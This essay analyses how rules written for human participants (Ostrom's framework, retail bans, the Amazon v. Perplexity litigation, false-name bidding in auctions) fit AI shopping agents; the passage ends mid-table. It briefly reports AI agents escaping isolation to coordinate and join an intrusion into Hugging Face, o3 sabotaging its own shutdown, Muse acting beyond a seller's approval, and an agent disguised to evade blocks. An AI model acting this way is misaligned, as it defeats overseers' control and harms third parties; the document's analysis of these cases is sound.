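# Governing AI Agents with Rules Designed for Human Participants

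## What rules written for people assume about participants

Markets, journals, roads and websites are shared systems with rules about who may take part and what each participant may do. People wrote almost all of these rules with other people in mind. AI agents, which can bid, buy or submit work with little step-by-step human direction, now act in the same systems. Some of the existing rules work badly for these agents, even when everyone follows them.

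The RealReal, a resale site for designer goods, lets a shopper hold an item for 20 minutes by placing it in a cart. In October 2026, reporters at the technology site The Verge used Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta had launched the month before, to keep items on hold for hours (Yildirim, *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). Other shoppers could not buy the items in the meantime. The test involved ten new listings from one brand, and the reporter, Mia Sato, did not intend to buy any of them, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026). It is unclear from that account whether Sato repeated the request every 20 minutes or Muse kept the cycle going unprompted.

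The site evidently had no effective cap on repeated holds, presumably because people would find it too tedious to spend a day putting the same ten items back into a cart. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, attributes part of the wider trouble between shops and agents to this habit of designing retail sites around human shoppers and their limits.

Few people order through outside assistants so far. Uber completed only four rides that customers booked this way in the third quarter of 2026, and DoorDash counted several hundred such orders out of 993 million, as Infobae (2026) reports in *Muse, el asistente de compras con IA de Meta, dejó de poder navegar en eBay*. The traffic could grow quickly, because Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. The cart example comes from a journalist's demonstration,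 and nobody has yet measured how often real shoppers do the same thing.

### Agents, principals and institutions

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents as systems that take a general instruction, form a plan and carry it out, entering into transactions along the way. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is whoever runs it and can stop or change it. When a shopper uses Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, the shopper is the principal and Meta is the operator, since Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Users also hold part of the operator's control because they can adjust or revoke Muse's permissions (The Paypers, *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout*, 2026). Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both principal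 and operator.

Economists have long used "principal" and "agent" for people, such as an owner and the manager she hires. The owner cannot write a contract that covers every situation the manager will meet. Hadfield and Koh see the same gap in AI, where a developer cannot specify a goal or reward that covers every case. An AI agent may therefore be very good at optimising while its principal is unsure what it is optimising.

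An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and enforcement that turns many participants' actions into joint outcomes. The economic historian Douglass North called institutions the rules of the game and distinguished them from organisations, the groups of people who play it. For example, eBay is an organisation, while the terms on which strangers buy and sell there make up an institution. A mechanism is the part of an institution that maps participants' actions to allocations and payments. In an auction, it is the rule that determines the winner and the price from the bids.

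### Ostrom's rule types and levels

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people govern shared water, forests and police services. To compare rules from very different places, Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, gives regulatory rules a common form in which participants with certain attributes must, must not or may do something under certain conditions, or else face a consequence. Her everyday example is buying alcohol. The attributes are usually an age and a type of identity card, and the conditions are mostly the days and hours when the shop may open. A rule of this kind defines its participants by human attributes such as age, which software does not have in the relevant sense.

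In a chapter with Sue Crawford, Ostrom sorts rules into seven types by the part of a situation each one directly affects. The examples on the right are invented.

| Rule type | What it settles | Example on a resale site |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave | Any adult with an email address may open an account |
| Position | Which roles exist | Buyer, seller, moderator |
| Choice | What someone in a role may do | A buyer may hold an item for 20 minutes |
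| Aggregation | How several people's choices combine | The first buyer to pay gets the item |
| Information | Who knows what | Buyers see a seller's ratings but not her lowest acceptable price |
| Payoff | Who gets or pays what | The site keeps a commission on each sale |
| Scope | Which outcomes participants may bring about | An order may end in a sale, a cancellation or a return |

Ostrom and Crawford stress that rules always operate alongside the physical world and the character of the community, and that default conditions apply where no rule exists. In the case of the cart, no choice rule capped repeated holds, so the limit was whatever a shopper could physically manage. Muse raised that limit without any change to the written rules. The RealReal responded by making it harder for shopping agents to log in, add items and check out, which mostly tightened the boundary. A cap on repeated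 holds would have been a new choice rule that applied to both people and agents.

Rules also sit at three levels. Operational rules govern everyday actions, such as the 20-minute hold. Collective-choice rules determine how operational rules may be changed, such as the procedure a shopping site's company follows to revise its user agreement. Constitutional-choice rules determine who has a say in that procedure, which for a company depends on company law and ownership. When a change requires several parties to agree, another rule must specify what happens if they don't. Ostrom cites laboratory work by Grether, Isaac and Plott in which this fallback rule determined the outcome when agreement had to be unanimous.

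So far, agents have mostly encountered operational rules, but the higher levels matter because someone has to repair those rules. In a policy analysts' guide to the same framework, Polski and Ostrom warn that reforms that ignore existing institutions will fail.

### What the rules take for granted

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) starts from the observation that economists know institutions only from human societies. A service contract, for example, combines a lasting provider, a competence, a duty to perform, control over the work, liability and a claim to payment. A human plumber carries all of these in one body, but the designer of an engineered agent can assign each to a different party. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) makes a similar argument about science. Both papers are mainly theoretical, so they suggest where human rules might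 fail without offering much evidence that they do. Törnberg also has a stake in the case for new institutions, because he runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents.

Ratings, suspensions and limits of one account per customer all depend on each participant being a single person with a lasting identity. A seller with 400 good reviews has a reason to behave well today because she will still be the same seller next year. But an agent's operator can copy, replace or reconfigure it, as Törnberg points out, and Gurney and Morstatter add that an agent can exist for only one task. The operator usually persists, so reputation can still work if other participants can find out who the operator is.

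The cart example failed because it assumed that participants' time is scarce. That scarcity also holds down the number of complaints, free trials, public comments and journal submissions, often without any written limit. Törnberg's main example is journal submissions. Writing a paper used to require substantial effort, which helped keep submissions within reach of the people available to review them. Agents can produce scientific claims at scale without any matching growth in reliable scrutiny, so the bottleneck moves to the reviewers. Gurney and Morstatter argue that copying agents changes where scarcity occurs but doesn't eliminate it, because computing power, access and verification can all remain limited.

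People also have to learn their skills, and a surgeon cannot transfer hers to a colleague overnight. Rules that count suppliers, such as a requirement to collect three competing bids, assume that each supplier acquired its competence separately. A developer can easily make exact copies of an agent's competence, so three bids may come from one source. Whether a copy counts as another supplier also depends on the rules. In a simulation by Gurney and Morstatter, the same copy was a new supplier under one set of rules but not a new participant under another. Copying is less of a problem for licensing exams, because one agent's pass is good evidence about an exact copy with the same tools and instructions, and better evidence than one medical graduate's pass is about a classmate.

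Sealed bids and ordinary haggling assume that people can keep their thoughts private. A buyer can keep her highest price to herself because nobody can look inside her head. Software can in principle be read, and Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Tennenholtz that shows how much this could change. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Now suppose that each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. If both submit the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both programs cooperate. A player who switches to a different program meets defection, so cooperation is stable without repeated dealings or outside enforcement. The same ability could help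 bidders keep to a secret agreement against a seller. For now, this is mostly a possibility for shopping agents, because reading the neural networks inside today's agents reveals little about what they will do.

Juries, panels of reviewers and market prices all combine many judgements, and they work because people's mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes cancel less when they are correlated. If each of *n* judgements has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*. Averaging a hundred judgements with independent errors (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to a hundredth of σ². With ρ = 0.5, it cuts the variance only to about half, roughly the same as averaging two independent judgements. Törnberg worries about correlated errors in peer review, because agents that look distinct may share an underlying model and its systematic errors.

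Prices are vulnerable in a similar way. Hadfield and Koh note that when agents buy on people's behalf and misjudge their preferences, prices can reflect those preferences less accurately. This does not happen if each consumer has little effect on the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A shared bias toward one marketplace would violate the second condition, however large the market.

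Written rules also rely on norms that they seldom mention. *Laws, Norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, a paper on Ostrom's approach, says that in some places the law roughly matches the rules people follow, in others it does so only when combined with widely held norms, and in others it has no evident relation to practice. Peer review needs norms because academic careers reward publishing far more than reviewing, and Törnberg credits professional reciprocity with helping to keep the system going. Agents have no such established obligations. They can develop conventions, but not necessarily useful ones. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation found an unauthorised communication channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took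 part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Rules written for people ultimately rely on fear of punishment. A sanction is a penalty that an institution imposes on a participant, or on its operator, for breaking a rule, and it deters only someone who would rather avoid it. It is unclear whether an agent would, since it typically has no money or liberty to lose and its operator can replace it after a ban. Törnberg concludes that accountability has to rest with identifiable human or organisational operators, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

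Some of these differences are more likely to last than others. Agents are easy to copy and can repeat a task with little effort because they are software, and better models will not change that. Whether agents make the same mistakes, and how they respond to a threatened penalty, will depend on the models and how operators run them. Törnberg treats agents' responses to incentives as an open empirical question.

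### The view that an agent is only a tool

Many people would say that an agent is a tool, like a browser or a spreadsheet, rather than a participant. The person using it remains the participant, and the existing rules still apply to that person. Hadfield and Koh observe that economists have mostly treated AI similarly until now, as something firms adopt in production. The advantages of this view are that somebody is always answerable for an act, nobody can escape a duty by delegating it, and nobody has to decide when software becomes independent enough to need its own rules.

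Companies already argue this way. In a legal dispute with Amazon, Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users, argues that those users authorised it to act. An appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in August 2026 without ending the dispute, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer applied the same idea to liability, warning that customers who give an agent their login details could be responsible for what it does. Gurney and Morstatter offer some theoretical support. They allow that a careful search for institutions suited to agents might keep leading back to the familiar human ones, which would suggest that those institutions work for reasons more basic than human limits.

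A minor mishap on Facebook Marketplace tests the tool view. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had listed a keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. Muse dealt with a buyer and arranged a pickup at Robb's building, where the buyer waited for about 20 minutes. An automatic reply told him Robb was there, although Robb was out. The buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating, as NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* recounts from Robb's screenshots. Robb says he never approved the pickup. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that a standing message setting had let Muse reply for him, but that he had expected another request for approval before any visit.

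The tool view assigns the rating to Robb because he allowed the replies, which is defensible as a judgment about blame. But a rating is also supposed to show later buyers how a seller behaves, and this one mostly shows how Muse behaved.

A larger problem is that naming the responsible person does not restore a limit that existed only because people get bored. Suppose that Sato was the shopper and Muse was her tool. She still followed the cart rule, and the other shoppers still could not buy the items. Similarly, a hundred reviewers can each answer for their own report and still all make the same mistake if they relied on the same model.

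The tool view seems right about who should be responsible for an agent, and Törnberg, who wants new institutions, largely agrees on that point. But the tool view is much less convincing as a reason to leave the rules unchanged. Hadfield and Koh reject the similar shortcut of keeping existing economic models and relabelling the people in them as agents. Some of their evidence is dated, such as a 2024 AI model's poor scores on economic reasoning. Their stronger argument, which doesn't depend on AI models being weak, is that when many agents interact, even slight differences from human behaviour can grow into large differences in the outcome.

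An agent encounters the parts of a rule set in roughly this order. The first is admission, where a site or journal decides whether to let the agent in. The second is identity, which covers whether several agents count as one participant or many, and who answers for them. Agents then meet limits on what each participant may use, followed by the mechanisms that allocate goods and set prices. All of this depends on compliance, which is harder to secure from a participant that may have nothing to lose. Change comes last, and the people who would have to agree to a new rule may include some who benefit from the old one.

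## Who may take part: bans, permissions and access rights

A website has four broad options for visiting agents. It can hold them to the same terms as people, ban them, admit only those it has approved, or admit any that identify themselves. In Ostrom's terms, these are all boundary rules. They differ mainly in who decides and in what the site must be able to detect.

| Entry rule | Who decides | What the site must detect | What happens on refusal |
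|---|---|---|---|
| Same terms as people | The shopper, by choosing to use an agent | Nothing | The site turns the agent away only where it would turn the shopper away |
| Ban | The site | Every agent, including those that look like ordinary browsers | The agent meets a warning or a blank page, and the shopper has to visit in person |
| Approved list | The site, usually after talks with the agent's operator | Whether a visitor is one of the approved agents | The operator can apply or negotiate |
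| Access on disclosure | The site sets the conditions and the operator decides whether to meet them | Agents that have not identified themselves | The operator can identify the agent and try again |

A site whose rules do not mention agents applies the same terms to agents and humans by default. This costs nothing to run, but it exposes the site to the cart problems The RealReal had.

A site can easily detect an AI agent when the agent's operator cooperates. With every request, a browser sends a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software in use. An operator can put the agent's name there or send the string of an ordinary browser. A site that receives a misleading string has to guess from other signs, such as the rhythm of the clicks or the network address behind them, and operators can disguise those too. In remarks that follow McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions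 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a 2007 case about software that helped ticket brokers buy concert seats. The facts are murky, but as he understands them, the software's maker relayed purchase requests through many network addresses to avoid blocks.

Where an agent runs also affects how easily a shop can recognise it. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the shopper's own computer, so its requests come from the shopper's usual IP address. Muse's requests come from Meta's cloud, presumably from addresses that a shop can learn to recognise.

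### What the large shopping sites do

eBay has written the most explicit ban. Since 20 February 2026, its user agreement has prohibited "buy-for-me" agents, bots driven by large language models, and any automated process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given express permission. Phonandroid's *eBay ne veut plus qu'un programme achète à votre place* quotes most of the clause, which is broader than the headlines suggested. It covers automated access for any purpose, and the purchasing agents are only examples.

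Two months earlier, eBay had revised its robots.txt, a public file that asks bots to stay out of parts of a site. Maruccia's *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots* reports that the new text reserved checkout for human users. eBay also used the file to block Perplexity's and Anthropic's bots, while Google's kept its access. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so putting the ban in the contract gave eBay a firmer basis for suing, as Lega Nerd's *eBay ha perso la pazienza* (2026) points out.

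For months, eBay's practice was looser than its user agreement. A reader of The Verge had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay, which worked for several weeks until Muse reported one weekend in early November that the site was blocking it. Infobae reports that Muse then sent users in some cases to outside sites that copy eBay's listings, so the block partly moved the activity elsewhere. eBay's spokesperson later said that the company has no blanket ban, and that it allows AI search and some agent-assisted navigation but blocks unauthorised scraping when it detects it. On 12 November, access still seemed inconsistent and eBay had not explained why Muse lost it, according to The Paypers. An operator would struggle to work out what eBay permits from its user agreement and its actions.

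eBay's rule exempts agents with express permission, so it could serve as an approved list, and the company says it is talking to potential partners. Target lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others, and it is unclear what separates the two. Shopify has gone furthest in allowing agents, opening its catalogue of a billion listings to those that buy on shoppers' behalf. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* notes that Muse can connect directly to Shopify instead of navigating pages designed for people.

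Amazon refuses all outside agents. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse and, after Meta declined, began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage but cannot see them.

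Amazon also has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, it places orders on other brands' sites, and Amazon says that it identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Of these examples, this is the closest to a rule that gives agents access if they identify themselves, though the only evidence is Amazon's own description. With an opt-out, the brand normally has to object, whereas Amazon faulted Meta for not asking first.

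### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of these refusals began before Muse existed. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by Perplexity's agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising Comet's agent as a normal Chrome browser. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

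Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. To win a civil claim under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information from a protected computer by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

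On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. In her view, a shopper's permission could not replace Amazon's. The order required Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the user blocked by the platform* (2026). The order never took effect because the appeals court put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

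The appeal depended on the meaning of the word "accessed". When a shopper asks Comet's assistant to find a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page, and the browser on the shopper's computer carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges drew much of this description from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others filed in support of Perplexity (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

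On 4 August, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. The panel reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. Either the shopper or Perplexity therefore had to be the one gaining access, and the panel chose the shopper because every request to Amazon came from the shopper's machine. It distinguished *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the precedent behind the March order, because the defendant's own systems in that case had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

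The panel also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. It applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. They found its claim that the assistant might miss the best price or product weak and abstract, and its security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

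The second step is the weaker one. The panel limited its holding to the two anti-hacking laws and the facts before it, and said the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Muse may be such an agent, since it runs in Meta's cloud. In reply, Meta could cite the Cablevision case, which Goldman mentions. The court in that case decided that the customers of a remote video recording service made the copies, because they pressed the button, even though the company supplied the service. But Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what agent makers do for their users, and to find at some point that a maker has crossed an "undefined and currently invisible line".

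Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. It accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and relied more on contract law. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. Such a claim would fit the August ruling, since an employee is a person who can access a computer. Neither company has won the case, but by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit and let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal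 Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

### What is left to contracts and blocking

The August ruling removed, for now, one legal means of keeping out one kind of agent, but it did not give agents a right to enter. A footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Seven weeks later, Amazon blocked Muse without needing a court order.

A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that scraping public LinkedIn profiles was not access without authorisation. The lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the case as a sign that such claims are viable. But hiQ was itself a party to the agreement it broke, partly by using fake profiles. With a shopping agent, the clearest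 party to the contract is the shopper, and a shop has little desire to sue its customers. To sue the agent's maker, the shop may have to show that the maker also accepted the terms, or rely on another claim such as trespass to chattels (here, interference with the shop's servers).

Blocking agents avoids those questions, but it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a site receives a million visits, 1,000 of them from agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. The site blocks 900 agents and 9,990 people, so about 92% of the visitors it turns away are human. These figures are invented, but the problem is real for any site where agents are still rare and hard to tell from people. A more cautious detector would flag fewer people but miss more agents. If agents identified themselves honestly, the site could avoid most of this guesswork.

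### What each side wants

Platforms' main public reason for keeping agents out is security, which is a reasonable concern. An agent with a shopper's login can see order histories and spend money. Automated traffic also costs money to handle, and Amazon argued in its complaint that it had to build new detection systems to filter out traffic from Comet. Both problems seem fixable by technical means, such as limited permissions and request caps.

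Advertising is harder to fix. Amazon earned roughly $68.6 billion from it in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and agents skip the sponsored listings. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes a statement in which Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Perplexity is Amazon's opponent, but Amazon would have this incentive even if its security worries were sincere. Génération-NT's *eBay déclare la guerre aux agents IA autonomes pour le shopping* suggests that agents hunting for the lowest price could reduce final prices on eBay and therefore its commission. Both companies are also developing their own shopping agents, so keeping rivals out protects those products too.

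Agent makers need access to the big stores, because an assistant that cannot shop at Amazon is much less useful. Perplexity argued in its appeal brief that the March injunction would let platforms use criminal statutes against competing technology that their own users choose to install (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back Amazons hacking claim targets regular browser users*, 2026). The argument is strongest when the agent does only what a shopper could do by hand, and weaker when it does so thousands of times.

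Shoppers share the makers' interest in choice, but some of their other interests differ. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes a class action, filed in November, alleging that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even when the user has turned off access to browsing history and never opened the assistant. No court has yet tested the claim. If it is true, a shopper who uses Comet to escape Amazon's tracking may be giving the data to Perplexity instead.

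Sellers have had less say in these disputes. A marketplace seller mostly wants the sale and may not mind whether the buyer saw any advertising. But an agent that recommends three products out of thousands can cut the other sellers off from the buyer. In December 2026, a Russian association of online sellers wrote to the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, asking for rules on shopping agents. It wants equal access to buyers, mandatory disclosure of any commercial interest behind an agent's recommendations, limits on an agent's authority, and a division of liability when a deal goes wrong. The government has said only that it will consider the letter, as Kommersant's *Продавцы маркетплейсов предложили разработать правила торговли через ИИ-агентов* reports. The sellers' worry suggests that if shoppers stop looking at sponsored listings, sellers may have to pay agent makers for recommendations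 instead, and shoppers would need to know about those payments.

### When it pays an agent to identify itself

Amazon demands that agents "operate openly", but a ban that relies on agents to identify themselves keeps out only the honest ones. Amazon had told Perplexity in advance that it would not admit Perplexity's agents, so an honest user-agent string would have done little for the company except make its agents easier to block.

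A small model shows what would change the operator's choice. Let *v* be the value of a successful visit to the operator, *d* the chance that the site catches a disguised agent, and *L* the operator's loss if that happens, such as a closed account or a lawsuit. Let *p* be the chance that the site admits an agent that identifies itself, and *b* any extra benefit of open access, such as clean product data. An agent that the site refuses earns nothing. Identifying the agent pays when

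*p*(*v* + *b*) > (1 − *d*)*v* − *dL*.

With *v* = 10, *d* = 0.3 and *L* = 5, a disguised visit is worth 5.5 to the operator on average. If open access has no extra benefit, the operator needs at least a 55% chance of admission for honesty to be the better choice. A benefit of 3 lowers the threshold to about 42%. If the site catches only one disguised agent in ten, the thresholds rise to 85% and 65%. When the site admits nobody (*p* = 0), the benefit doesn't matter because no honest agent receives it, and the site depends entirely on detection and penalties.

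Admitting agents may cost the shop advertising revenue, but the shop can charge an entry fee. Suppose that each agent visit costs the shop 2 after counting its commission on sales. Under a ban, seven in ten disguised agents still get through, so the shop loses 1.4 per attempted visit. Any fee above 0.6 would therefore leave it better off than the ban. The operator would pay up to 4.5 for certain access in place of a disguised visit, so a fee between 0.6 and 4.5 would benefit both sides. If the shop instead expects to lose 20 per visit, perhaps because it fears losing the customer to a rival assistant for good, it would want a fee of more than 6, which the operator would refuse. This may be close to Amazon's position, and it would explain why better security promises from Meta have not settled the dispute.

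The numbers are illustrative, and *L* varies by operator. Meta's is larger than an anonymous scraper's because Meta has more to lose from an open dispute with Amazon. Even so, Amazon says that Muse did not identify itself.

A platform that wants agents to identify themselves therefore has to offer them a practical benefit as well as permission. Shopify's open catalogue, for example, gives agents information that a disguised browser would have to piece together from web pages. A more cautious shop could let identified agents search freely but require a person to confirm each order. That would answer eBay's stated objection to orders without human review, and Muse already asks its users to confirm sensitive actions. Shops must also treat disguised agents clearly worse than identified ones, because an operator whose agent would be blocked either way has little to lose by disguising it.

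Operators also need to trust that the offer will last, because once an operator has identified its agent, the shop can more easily block it, show it worse prices or raise the fee. An operator that expects this will not identify its agent, even if the current terms are good. Shops would make the offer easier to believe by publishing their criteria, giving notice before changes and stating a reason for each refusal. eBay blocked Muse without explanation, which gave operators reason to doubt such offers.

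Good terms for identified agents will also attract impostors, because anyone can copy a user-agent string. A scraper that calls itself Muse would get Muse's access, and Meta would be blamed for what the scraper did. The shop needs an agent identifier, which is a record the shop can verify that links the agent to its operator and permissions.

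## Counting agents and tracing them to a responsible party

If ten agents visit a shop, the shop has to decide whether they count as ten customers or one, even when it can verify who runs each agent. Many rules depend on such a count. An election gives each voter one ballot, and a ticket seller may allow two seats per customer. A site that suspends accounts after three violations in effect tolerates two from each participant, so an operator with 100 accounts can break the rule 200 times without losing any.

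Counting people is easy because each has one body. But an operator can copy an agent, fork it into versions whose instructions and memories later differ, or merge several agents into one. Suppose an agent has earned 400 good reviews on a marketplace site and its operator forks it in two. If both versions keep the reviews, the operator can use one to cheat buyers while the other's record stays clean. If neither keeps them, an honest operator loses a reputation it earned. If an operator merges a suspended agent with another, the site has to decide whether the suspension applies to the combined agent.

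*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides the problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity connects an agent's action to the people responsible for it. Thick identity sorts AI processes into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. The paper illustrates thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so a court should treat the twins as two agents. If the twins are happy as long as either one succeeds, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on misbehaving, so a court should treat them as one.

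It is hard to know which case applies to a set of AI copies. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the models may have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt, and newer models may behave differently.

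### Bidding under two names

False-name participation is one party taking part under several identities. Its effects are easy to calculate in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which lets people bid on combinations of items. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total bids. Each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders, which is the most they could have obtained without it minus what they obtain with it. The auction is strategy-proof, meaning that a bidder with only one name can do no better than bid its true values.

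Suppose two items, A and B, are for sale. Bidder 1 wants only the pair, which it values at 10. Bidder 2 also wants the pair but values it at 8. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins. Bidder 2 would have obtained 8 if bidder 1 had not taken part, so bidder 1 pays 8 and gains 2. Bidder 2 cannot profit by exaggerating under its own name. A bid of 18 for the pair would win, but bidder 2 would pay 10 and lose 2.

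Now suppose that bidder 2 opens two accounts. One bids 9 for A and the other bids 9 for B. Together they offer 18, which beats 10, so each account wins its item. If the account bidding on A were absent, the best allocation would give bidder 1 the pair, for a total of 10. With that account present, the others' total is the 9 that the second account bid for B. The payment for A is therefore

10 − 9 = 1.

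The same calculation gives a payment of 1 for B. Bidder 2 pays a total of 2 for a pair worth 8 to it and gains 6. The seller's revenue falls from 8 to 2, and the items go to the bidder who values them less. The trick works because, when the auctioneer calculates what one account owes, it treats the other account's bid of 9 as a benefit to somebody else.

This strategy can lose money. If bidder 1 had valued the pair at 15, each account would have paid 15 − 9 = 6, and bidder 2 would have spent 12 on something worth 8. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) gives one example in which false names help the bidder and one in which they hurt.

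Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding truthfully under one name, whatever the others do. They prove that no such auction can always give the items to the bidders who value them most. Their argument runs as follows, with numbers filled in:

1. Xavier wants only A and Yara wants only B, each at a value of 7. Zoe wants only the pair, at 12. Xavier and Yara should win, because 14 beats 12. Xavier would still have to win if he valued A at just over 5, and the auction could not then charge him more than that. He could always claim that lower value, so his price can be at most about 5. The same holds for Yara.
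2. Replace Xavier and Yara with Wendy, who values each item at 7. She could pose as both of them and pay about 10 in total, so a false-name-proof auction cannot charge her more than that when she bids honestly.
3. Suppose instead that Wendy values each item at 5.5. Zoe should now win, because 12 beats 11. But Wendy can claim to value each item at 7, win both and pay about 10 for items worth 11 to her. Honesty is no longer her best choice, which contradicts the assumption.

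An auctioneer that cannot check identities therefore has to give up some efficiency. *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, by Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, shows that under fairly general conditions, a false-name-proof auction of *m* items can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the highest possible total value. That is two-thirds with two items and one-fifth with nine. These are worst cases, and an ordinary sale may lose much less.

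VCG is already false-name-proof in some markets. Yokoo and colleagues show that this is true whenever a new bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. The two-account example violates this condition. The bid of 9 for A adds nothing when bidder 1 is the only rival, because 10 still beats 9, but it adds 8 once the second account has bid for B. The condition holds when the items are identical and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the previous one. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives another condition, which concerns only a bidder's rivals. A bidder can't profit from false names if each extra item adds less to the rivals' combined value as they receive more items. An organiser selling identical units may therefore not need to check names, while one selling take-off and landing slots, which are worth more together, probably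 does.

The problem of one person posing as several predates AI agents. Yokoo and colleagues were writing about people with spare email addresses. Agents mainly make it easier to run many identities that each behave like a separate customer.

### Three rules for the same copy

Even an organiser that knows which agents are copies needs a rule for counting them. The simulation by Gurney and Morstatter mentioned earlier shows how much the rule matters. It starts with 16 route-planning providers and copies each one's planning ability exactly. Eight customers post 64 tasks and set aside the payment in advance, and the tasks compete for four computing slots. The researchers ran the simulation under three rules.

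| Rule for copies | Who owes the work and who gets paid | Count at the end |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The copy owes the work and keeps the payment | 40 participants (16 providers, 16 copies, 8 customers) |
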